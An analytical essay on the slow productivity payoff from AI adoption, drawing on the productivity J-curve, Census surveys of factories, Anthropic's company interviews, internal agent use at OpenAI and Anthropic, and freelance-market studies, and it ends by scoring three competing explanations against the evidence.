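Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Shinkyu Yang (2002) found that stock markets valued each dollar of a firm's computers at several dollars. They concluded that the extra value came from the training, processes and know-how that firms had built up around their computers.

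### Deriving the productivity J-curve

Official statistics mostly leave out such investments. If an employee spends a month designing a better way to handle claims, statisticians record the wages and the claims that did not get done, but not the new process. Brynjolfsson and colleagues showed in 2021 how this distorts measured productivity. In a simplified version of their argument, Y is the output that statisticians count and N is the value of the uncounted work on processes, training and data. K is machines and buildings, L is labour, U is the stock of know-how that N has built up so far, and A is true productivity. Then

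Y + N = A · F(K, L, U)

where F turns the three inputs into output. Suppose A, K and L stay the same. From one year to the next, counted output changes by about

ΔY = m · ΔU − ΔN

where m is the extra output that one more dollar of know-how produces each year. When a firm starts reorganising, N jumps and U is still close to zero, so counted output falls. Later N shrinks while U keeps paying, so counted output rises above where it began. Plotted over time, measured productivity looks like a letter J. True productivity, A, has not changed at any point. Statisticians first underestimate productivity growth and later overestimate it, because they credit productivity with gains that came from earlier investment.

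In a hypothetical office, ten people each produce $100,000 a year. They spend 10% of their time redesigning their work in each of the first two years and 5% in the third. Each dollar's worth of that time raises annual output by 30 cents from the following year onwards, and for simplicity this gain never fades.

| Year | Hidden investment | Know-how at start of year | Counted output | Counted output plus hidden investment |
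|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | $100,000 | $0 | $900,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 2 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $930,000 | $1,030,000 |
| 3 | $50,000 | $200,000 | $1,010,000 | $1,060,000 |
| 4 | $0 | $250,000 | $1,075,000 | $1,075,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% in the first year and rises by 8.6% in the third. When the hidden investment is counted, output never falls and never grows by more than 3% a year. The office makes up for its lost output only in the sixth year. AI subscriptions at $100 a month per employee would cost $12,000 a year, while the redesign costs $250,000 in total.

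After two years, a manager can hardly tell this project from a failure by its figures. If the redesign had been worthless, counted output in the second year would have been $900,000 instead of $930,000, and losing one customer could hide that difference. The J-curve therefore makes it easy to excuse a bad investment, and only later gains can show that the early losses were justified.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the hidden investment across the whole American economy from the value that stock markets put on firms' research, software and computers. In the 2018 version, true productivity was 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017, so official statistics understated growth between those dates by about 0.3 percentage points a year. American labour productivity growth slowed by more than a percentage point after 2004, so most of the slowdown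 must have had other causes. The effect was strongest for software. It was small but growing for AI, in data that end before companies had language models to deploy.

### AI in American factories

The J-curve also appears in data on individual factories. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the Census Bureau to survey manufacturers about their use of AI in 2017 and 2021, and linked the answers to records of the plants' performance. The survey was compulsory and covered about 28,500 plants. It defined AI as any system that learns about its surroundings and makes predictions or decisions, such as a camera that spots faulty parts. Only 22.8% of the plants used any AI in 2021. McElheran and colleagues (2026) name cost and the lack of a suitable use as the main barriers in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*.

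Plants that used more AI were at first less productive, with each one-standard-deviation increase in AI use associated with a 1.33% fall in total factor productivity. To separate cause from effect, McElheran and colleagues compared plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on whether they had staff with AI expertise. For those plants, the estimated productivity loss was about 44%. They warn that this estimate does not apply to digitally advanced firms that would have adopted AI anyway. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, because a loss that large would put many factories out of business.

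Part of the loss was real, unlike the accounting error in the theoretical J-curve. Plants that adopted AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff in the short run. Older plants did worst. When they reorganised, they gave up structured management practices that had worked well before, such as those of lean manufacturing, and this caused about half of their loss.

Plants that got through the dip grew faster on average. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use went with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2021. Across firms of all ages, greater AI use went with employment growth of 0.8% in four years, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5%. These averages leave out the plants that closed, which makes the effects of AI look better than they were. The researchers also don't know the year each plant adopted AI, so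 they can't say how long the dip lasts.

MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* quotes McElheran as saying that "AI isn't plug-and-play". This fairly describes machinery on a production line, but it is less clear how far it applies to language models, which an office can start using without changing its equipment.

### What 58 companies told Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on current AI comes from Anthropic. Its economists Nathan Wilmers, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory held 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use its models, and recorded almost 300 uses of AI. Two 2026 articles, *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 and *AI se vyplatila tam, kde firmy přestavěly organizaci* on the Czech site AI Founders, give the results for the uses whose effects the interviewees described.

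| Main result | Share of uses |
|---|---|
| Higher output, better quality or new products | 55% |
| Lower costs | 19% |
| Less tedious work or more free time for staff | 7% |
| No business value so far | about 19% |

In about a quarter of the uses without any value, checking the AI's work had consumed all the time it saved.

Interviewees most valued the uses that had required the most reorganisation. Some companies had combined the jobs of product manager, designer, programmer and tester, so that one person could take a product from idea to release. Others had merged the work of finding customers, selling to them and looking after them. A construction company now uses an AI agent to collect progress reports from its building sites, which project managers used to do by telephone every morning. The managers now spend that time talking to clients about more important problems.

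Tools that fitted into the existing working day, such as help with presentations or quick data queries, brought the least benefit. An operations director at a hospitality company explained that an individual has no authority to change how the work gets done. An equipment maker found that AI could easily translate its product's interface into ten languages, but dropped the idea because it had no support staff who spoke them.

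The companies are not a representative sample, because all of them were paying for Claude and had agreed to talk to the firm that makes it. A company that had tried AI and given up would not have been included. The link between reorganisation and value also rests on interviewees' own descriptions of both. A manager who has merged three departments has a reason to call the result worthwhile, and companies probably reorganise most around uses that have already proved valuable. The interviews fit the older evidence on computers, but they can't show that reorganising causes the gains.

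They also measure value rather than full automation. Most of the value came from the same people producing more or better work. A product manager who now also designs and tests, for example, is using AI to augment their work. Only some changes, like the morning calls, took a task away from people altogether.

Few American firms have reorganised much around AI. The Census figures given earlier imply that fewer than 3% had built new workflows for it, and Genpact's survey also found that far more firms had agents than had changed how they operate. If reorganising does cause the gains, most firms have yet to see them.

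### People who have to check the output

The most common obstacle in the interviews was too much AI output to check, with 49 mentions. Staff resistance had 43, the need for expert review and testing 42, sceptical customers 13 and regulation only four. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found the same shortage of human attention among the company's staff.

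AI Founders concludes from these counts that the model is not the bottleneck and that a better one would only lengthen the queue for checking. But the queue disappears once the model is reliable enough for the firm to stop checking, as in the invoice example. The interviews therefore can't rule out the model gap, because overworked reviewers would be one sign of it.

One company expected an approval tool to double the number of documents each reviewer could handle and to cut the following year's hiring by more than 90%. Some reviewers got down to two minutes a document, while others still took more than ten. Managers found it hard to persuade people to handle twice as many documents and considered giving them gift cards. All the reviewers had the same model and software, so the difference in speed must have come from how they worked. Some of the fast reviewers may have approved documents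 without reading them properly, though, in which case the slow ones were doing the job as intended.

### Why employees resist

Employees often have little to gain from helping their employer automate work. Only 7% of the uses mainly benefited staff, and 1% gave them more time off. An employee who automates ten hours of a 40-hour week may be given ten hours of other work for the same pay if they report it, but has those hours free if they say nothing. One executive complained about this and suspected that staff were keeping quiet so that they could walk their dogs.

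Some people who hide how they use AI are enthusiasts. 虎嗅网 describes a legal assistant who expected to lose his job for using AI when two partners called him in. They had noticed that his letters were better than his colleagues' and wanted to know how he wrote his prompts. He refused to share his method, which he saw as his advantage. If many employees do the same, managers' survey answers understate how much work AI has taken over.

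Others refuse to help because automating a specialist's work usually requires that specialist to write instructions and judge the results. One interviewee compared this to building one's own coffin. Their fear of losing their jobs has some basis, although dismissals were rare. Two companies had cut jobs outright after automating them, five had dismissed employees who refused to use AI, and two thirds had reduced hiring.

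In a June 2026 survey of 1,005 American workers by the software marketplace Software Finder, half said they actively resisted new AI tools. 45% gave fear of becoming replaceable as the reason, and only 16% thought their company was adopting AI for its business value rather than because of hype or competition. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI*, reports these results and a study by the investment firm Apollo. Apollo's economists found slower wage growth in occupations where people use Claude more, and no change in employment. If AI caused the slower wage growth, workers are right to suspect that their employers keep most of the gains.

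The sabotage in Lichtenberg's headline is hard to assess without knowing what people admitted to, because an employee who feeds the company chatbot false data does much more harm than one who ignores it. The figure for resistance is also hard to interpret, because people are partly resisting their employer's plan for AI. Many people seem willing to use AI when they choose the tool and keep the time it saves, since the Census Bureau found employees using it at firms that had not adopted it.

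Workers' resistance can delay the use of a working system, which makes it part of the diffusion gap. Better models may well increase this resistance, but employers can reduce it by sharing the gains. One law firm no longer needs its junior lawyers to write some first drafts, and it now has them revise the AI's drafts with senior colleagues. The juniors have a reason to cooperate because they still learn how to judge a document.

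### Whether the comparison with electricity holds

Economists cite the electric motor because it eventually brought large gains. Technologies that started slowly and never delivered such gains are less famous, so a slow start does not by itself show that large gains will follow. Sceptics also argued that electricity and computers had little in common. David answered them in a later paper with further evidence, and argued that a new general-purpose technology should be expected to have several effects at once, of which slow complementary inventions are only one. AI could likewise be held back by both slow reorganisation and its own faults.

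AI also differs from a motor in that it may require less reorganising. A motor could turn a shaft but could not learn the factory's other work, whereas a language model can read the documents a clerk reads and, increasingly, operate the clerk's software. Patel's comparison with skilled immigrants depends on this, because employers do not rebuild an office whenever they hire someone.

If models were reliable enough, companies could fully automate many more tasks with little reorganisation, but large productivity gains may require more. An agent that settles invoice disputes without supervision can replace the clerk's work on that task and leave every other department as it was. The company has to write down its rules, supply the data and stop checking the agent's work, but no one needs a new job description. However, if a dispute takes three days because it waits in two other departments'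 queues, an instant agent saves the clerk's time but barely shortens the wait.

The interview evidence is inconclusive. The low-value tools that fitted into existing work were mostly assistants that somebody still had to prompt, so their poor results are weak evidence about agents that take over a whole task. It is quite possible that companies have to reorganise today mainly to make room for checking, and that better models would remove part of the need to reorganise.

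New firms can also skip the transition because they have no old building to write off, which is one reason why younger plants did better with industrial AI. Six AI-based start-ups that Anthropic interviewed estimated that they would need, on average, four times as many staff without AI. One chief operating officer spent 90% of the operating budget on AI and 10% on people. Taken literally, the estimate means that AI saves three quarters of the work these start-ups would otherwise need people to do. This is not directly comparable with the 1% or less that firms in general have fully automated, because the start-ups' savings include augmentation. Without AI, a start-up would probably also have attempted less instead of hiring four times as many people.

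New firms would need years to change the national figures by themselves. Firms in their first year employ roughly 2% of American workers. Even if every new firm from now on organised itself around AI, and each year's new firms kept their combined share of employment, they would employ only about a fifth of workers after ten years. They could take a larger share of sales much sooner, since they need fewer people to produce the same amount, and that would put pressure on older competitors to reorganise too. The pressure is weakest where customers can't easily switch, as with hospitals, or where licensing rules keep newcomers out.

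## Cases that separate the three explanations

In a start-up built around AI, old habits can't be why people still do some of the work. The companies that make the models are a better test because missing software shouldn't be the reason there either, so the work people still do should mostly reflect the limits of the models.

### Research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents, without human help, completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. From August to mid-October, the estimated success rate was 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

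These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. If researchers delegated half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, agents would have finished 23% of all such tasks alone. OpenAI also cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better models may explain only part of the increase. OpenAI's earlier report from September, *Research acceleration* (2026), used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If agents failed those tasks more often than the others, the September success rates are too high.

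Researchers may still check the tasks that agents finish alone. With the invented costs in the invoice example, an agent is worth using if it succeeds at least 35% of the time, and worth leaving unchecked only above 92.5%. By those thresholds, OpenAI would not use agents for serving code and would supervise them on everything else. A missed fault in a training run can cost far more than a wrong invoice, so an agent would probably need an even higher success rate to monitor a run unsupervised.

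In the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person. Google DeepMind counts code changes and OpenAI counts delegated tasks, so the figures can't show which company has automated more. But both results fit the model gap, because neither company lacks software or motivation.

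Even so, the model gap can't explain everything at OpenAI. In October the median researcher there got through $2,400 worth of agent use a day at list prices, while a researcher at the 90th percentile got through $23,000 worth. Fortune (2026) reports that a few people seem comfortable working out how to use many agents, while most use them "more sparingly and hesitantly". Some of the difference comes from people having different jobs, because OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects. The rest looks like slow adoption, even though the company has little reason to be slow.

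The spending also shows why AI companies are an imperfect guide to how other firms will use AI. For $2,400 a day, a customer could hire two engineers at the $1,000 a day assumed earlier. OpenAI pays less than a customer would for the same use because it runs its own models, so it can afford uses on which another firm would lose money.

### Human attention at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), relaying a Guardian article, says that agents at Anthropic have logged more working hours than employees since May 2026. The Korean summary *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026) notes that by August, the agents that employees started and talked to worked six hours for every hour employees worked, and 19 in the research organisation. OpenAI's research organisation counted 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday that month.

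Hours of runtime are a poor measure of work done, because an agent that makes no progress all night adds as many hours as one that finishes the job. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times the runtime produces 3.1 times the research.

Agents at Anthropic also spend most of their time waiting. The Korean summary puts waits for human input at about 80% of the time in interactive sessions. If so, eliminating those waits would let agents do at most five times as much in the same sessions. But *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the figure as 80% of the delays, which is a weaker claim. The software engineer Hochstein (2026) objects in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that Anthropic's economists never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle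 agent costs almost nothing, so the waiting matters only if the work it delays is worth having.

Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Anthropic's staff now spend about 22% of their time managing agents, up from 10% a year earlier, and the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings. If people have to read the output because it is often wrong, the model gap is causing the shortage of attention. If they are busy deciding what the agents should do next, more accurate agents would make the shortage worse. The published figures don't separate time spent checking output from time spent deciding what agents should do.

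A comparison of 192 engineers who took up agents with 74 who did not gives a better view of adoption, because all of them worked at the same company and could use the same models. The adopters added much more code afterwards, and people deleted or undid agent-written code no more often than human-written code. Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that engineers did not take up agents at random, so those with the most suitable work may have started first. Still, 28% of the engineers did not take up agents, which is surprisingly high for a company that makes coding agents.

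The team behind Claude Code has gone furthest in changing how people check AI's work. Claude writes roughly 90% of the team's code, and according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), nobody on the team has a complete mental picture of the program. One proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, which suggests software did most of the reviewing. The team admits it still lacks one of the controls it wants. If it can safely leave most reviews to software, it will have moved closer to full automation by changing the checks as well as the model.

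### Lawyers and recruiters at AI companies

Legal and recruiting departments at AI companies are a better test than coding and research of whether these companies are ahead in automation because of their tools or because of their enthusiasm. The companies have plenty of both for coding and research, but only enthusiasm would also put their lawyers and recruiters far ahead of those at other companies.

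OpenAI reports that its legal, finance and recruiting staff began doing most of their AI work through its agent Codex around April 2026. They switched later than other departments but much faster. The average lawyer or recruiter there now produces more than 85% of their AI output with Codex. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the median active user's output grew 56-fold in research, 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in the legal department. The starting levels are unknown, so these multiples don't show which department uses agents most.

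The lawyers switched to Codex later than the researchers, although they worked at the same company. Codex began as a programming tool, so the software may have suited the lawyers badly at first, or the models may have been worse at legal work. Caution could also explain the delay, but cautious people usually change their habits gradually. The lawyers' fast switch suggests that the product or the model had become good enough in the spring, although a push from managers could have had the same effect.

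Anthropic has also seen gains outside programming, with more contracts processed and more sales closed per salesperson. These gains are evidence against the idea that AI companies are ahead only in code, but they don't show how much of the work is fully automated.

### How far to trust the companies' figures

Researchers interviewed by the Guardian questioned why Anthropic had published its employment report shortly before an expected stock-market listing. A company about to sell shares benefits from describing its staff as "a thin layer atop a growing contingent of AI agents". But the same companies also publish figures that don't flatter them, such as OpenAI's 25% for serving code. The website The State of AI reports that Anthropic found a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement of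 the true productivity gain".

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, gives reasons why the eightfold increase in code might mean little. AI-written code can be longer than it needs to be. Programmers may also use AI to write code they would never have bothered with before, at more than 20 times the usual speed. METR considers the possibility that such code is only 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code. If all the additional code were of that kind, an engineer who wrote eight times as much would produce only 1.35 to 2.4 times as much value (1 + 7 × 0.05 and 1 + 7 × 0.2).

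Faster programmers don't speed up research by the same amount. In a recurring Anthropic test of making training code run faster, a model from May 2025 made the code about 3 times as fast, and one from April 2026 made it about 52 times as fast. Yet Anthropic put the later model's overall gain to its research and development at "well short of" a doubling. METR thinks this is compatible with researchers working more than twice as fast. Limited computing power may explain the difference, since an experiment needs the same chips however quickly someone wrote its code.

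OpenAI's data fit this explanation. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's available computing power had also grown. Grendel1209 (2026), commenting pseudonymously on OpenAI's November charts in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, notes that agent use had risen about 900% since July while experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. This is one reader's interpretation, and the experiments may have become larger or better chosen.

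When asked hypothetically in a survey, the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's staff to keep the agents. Taken literally, this means that 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 without them, a gain of about 67% per person. That number is plausible, but it depends on researchers judging their own productivity correctly.

The companies' counts of hours, code and spending are therefore believable, but they don't reliably measure value. Their success rates are more informative, but each company chose its own method and tasks. The limits each company admits in its report are the most trustworthy evidence, because a seller of AI has little to gain from inventing them.

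### Programming outside the AI companies

Programming is the best test among ordinary jobs. The law rarely requires a licence to write code, tools are plentiful, and programmers adopt them quickly. Anthropic reports that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, has more than doubled since late 2025. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

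In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, a June 2026 essay that the programmer Willison (2026) quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there is already enough evidence to reject the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once it passes some level of ability. If that holds in software engineering, which has so few regulatory barriers, they expect most other professions to be even safer. Part of their evidence comes from New York, which in March 2025 added a box about AI to the notices that employers must file before large layoffs. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, and none ticked the box.

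An empty automation box on a layoff notice is weak evidence that software didn't replace workers. Companies may not want to say publicly that it did, and a firm that stops hiring files no notice. At Anthropic, junior people fell from 27% to 9% of new technical hires, a change that no layoff notice would record.

The essay's argument about what programmers do besides writing code is more persuasive. Narayanan and Kapoor name three bottlenecks: deciding what to build, verifying the result and answering for it, and the deep understanding of the code and the business that this requires. Better models won't remove the need for someone to answer for the result, because law and contracts impose it. But a model that knew a business as well as its engineers do could make many of the decisions and checks itself, so the need for human understanding may reflect a gap in what models can do. The Claude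 Code team is a partial counterexample to the need for deep understanding, since it works without a complete picture of its program. But Willison says the value he adds depends on how deeply he understands the problem and the agents' solution.

A randomised trial can separate AI's effect on the work from people's willingness to adopt it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

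The developers knew their projects far better than any model could, so the models' lack of context may have caused the delay as much as their lack of ability. The trial used models from the first half of 2025, so it can't show how fast programmers work with today's agents. The developers' misjudgement matters more for current evidence, because people who save effort may believe they are saving time. That is a reason to be careful with OpenAI's survey and any other that asks people how much AI helps them.

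Anthropic estimates that language models could in theory cover 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, while Claude covers 33% in practice, according to TechInformed. This 61-point gap is far larger than the amount of work that firms could fully automate and haven't. The 94% includes any task that a model could make at least twice as fast, even if a person would still do it, and the 33% leaves out other companies' models. For computer programmers alone, Claude's coverage is 75%.

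### Freelance work

A client on a freelance platform can replace a person with AI by not posting the next job, without reorganising a department or dismissing anyone. The economist Xiang Hui, who studied the platform Upwork with Oren Reshef, chose it because "there is little friction in this marketplace", according to WashU Olin's *Study* (2023). If firms automate little because reorganising is slow, clients on Upwork should have automated much more.

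Early studies found clear but limited effects. After the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, monthly earnings in writing and similar work fell by 5.2% compared with less affected occupations. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* describes another study, of 1.4 million job listings up to July 2023, which found that demand for automation-prone work fell by 21% relative to manual work. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) reports that by June 2025, Upwork's own data showed AI replacing simple, repetitive work and raising demand for AI-related jobs. Upwork earns money from contracts, so it has a reason to emphasise the new demand.

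The longest record comes from Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang at the University of California, Los Angeles, who followed 49,610 freelancers and about 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared work that AI could help with a great deal, such as translation, with work it could help with little, such as photography. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand in the most exposed categories fell by about 7%. That is a small loss for more than three years in a market with so little friction, which is evidence against slow adoption as the main explanation.

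The models of the time may not have been good enough. Until July 2026, the best published score on the Remote Labor Index, which uses projects from the same platform, was about 4%. But that test includes a lot of design, video and audio work, and models were much better at translation and writing, where the need for checks probably mattered more. A client who can't read Japanese can't judge an AI's Japanese translation, and may be paying the freelancer mainly to be responsible for it.

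Human work can also fall much more than the number of contracts, because freelancers use AI too. By the exposure measure that Siddiq and Zhang used, AI could at least halve the time needed for about 80% of translation tasks. If those tasks took 80% of translators' hours and every translator used AI to halve that time, each contract would take 40% less time. With 7% fewer contracts, the hours people worked would fall by 44% (1 − 0.93 × 0.6). This is an extreme case, and the work would still count as augmentation.

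Changes in whom clients hire suggest that something like this is happening. From mid-2025 to early 2026, cheaper freelancers in the most exposed categories won about 7.9% more contracts than the earlier trend predicted. Profiles, credentials and ratings became worse predictors of who got the work. UCLA Anderson Review explains that AI narrows the gap between what highly skilled and less experienced people can produce, so clients may see less reason to pay for skill. A general squeeze on clients' budgets could also have helped cheaper freelancers, but the comparison with less exposed work makes that an unlikely cause.

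Very small firms have equally little bureaucracy, but most have nobody who can build software, so their failures to automate could come from the application layer. Patel is an exception, since he built his own tools and still had to hire people, but one podcaster's experience is weak evidence about small firms in general.

The freelance market will soon provide a much harder test. The best agent now completes 41.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, ten times the share when Siddiq and Zhang's data ended. If the model gap protected freelancers, demand for design, video and similar work should fall sharply during 2027. If demand hardly changes, clients must have other reasons for hiring people.

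### Jumps and steady growth

The model-gap explanation predicts that automation will jump soon after a better model comes out. Automation of freelance work did jump after ChatGPT appeared, but probably as much because of the product as the model. OpenAI was already selling programmers access to closely related models, and ChatGPT put one in a free chat window that anyone could use. The model had also changed, because OpenAI had trained it further for conversation.

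The extra demand for freelancers with strong profiles shrank gradually after the launch, by 6.2% on average and by 10.3% by early 2026. Models improved in steps over those years, but the freelance data show no comparable steps.

A smooth rise doesn't rule out the model gap, because firms react to a new model at different speeds. Suppose a release makes a set of tasks worth automating, and firms take a year on average to respond, with the same chance of acting in any month. Only 8% of the eventual change appears in the first month and 22% in the first three (1 − e^(−t/12) after t months). If a new release arrives every few months, the effects overlap and the national figure rises almost in a straight line, even though better models cause all the growth.

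Jumps should therefore be easier to see for a single task in a single firm. Epoch's switch to AI for basic charts was one such jump. OpenAI's lawyers' sudden move to Codex looks like another, at least in how much they used it.

Agents inside OpenAI have also improved faster than AI has spread among firms. The odds that an agent finishes a two-to-four-hour task alone nearly tripled in seven months, from 0.30 in March to 0.85 in October. The odds that an American firm uses AI, taken from the Census readings, rose by a little over half in ten and a half months. The measures are very different, and researchers may have given the agents easier tasks by October. But if ability is growing that much faster than use, slow adoption will account for an increasing share of the shortfall, even if models are the main obstacle today.

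### Scoring the predictions

The opening section described what each explanation predicts in four cases. The table gives the result for each prediction. A prediction about automation counts as untested if the only evidence is about the use of AI.

| | Model gap | Application-layer gap | Diffusion gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small firms** | Untested: no survey compares the same task in small and large firms | Untested: nobody has followed small firms before and after a ready-made product arrived | Partly met: large firms use AI more, and younger factories coped better with it |
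| **AI companies themselves** | Met: people still step in on much of the research and coding | Partly met: OpenAI's lawyers moved to agents after its programmers, but then caught up quickly | Met for use in the departments with figures, untested for automation |
| **A new model release** | Met for single tasks such as Epoch's charts, failed for firms as a whole | Partly met: ChatGPT changed freelance hiring although similar models already existed | Partly met: national use rises without visible jumps, but releases never stop for long enough to test the rest |
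| **Two firms using the same model** | Failed for use, since people in the same occupation differ widely; untested for automation | Untested: no study follows a laggard that buys the leader's software | Partly met: reviewers with the same tool worked at very different speeds |

Counting the verdicts would be misleading because the evidence behind them varies so much in quality. The result for AI companies is the strongest in the model-gap column. It comes from detailed records at companies where the other explanations should matter least, and those companies had no reason to invent the shortcomings. The comparison of firms that use the same model is much weaker because most of its evidence concerns individual workers rather than firms.

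A steady national figure is only weak evidence for the diffusion gap and against the model gap. The model gap predicts that automation will jump after new models are released, but surveys that count firms miss further automation within each firm, and overlapping releases would hide most of the jumps anyway.

The application-layer gap has the most untested predictions because its effects are hard to isolate. Firms that buy good software usually reorganise around it as they adopt it, and suppliers often improve the software and upgrade its model in the same update. AI companies could test some of these predictions with little extra work, since they already run payrolls and pay suppliers. Each could publish the share of payslips and invoices that no person checked, then repeat the count after changing only the software or only the model.
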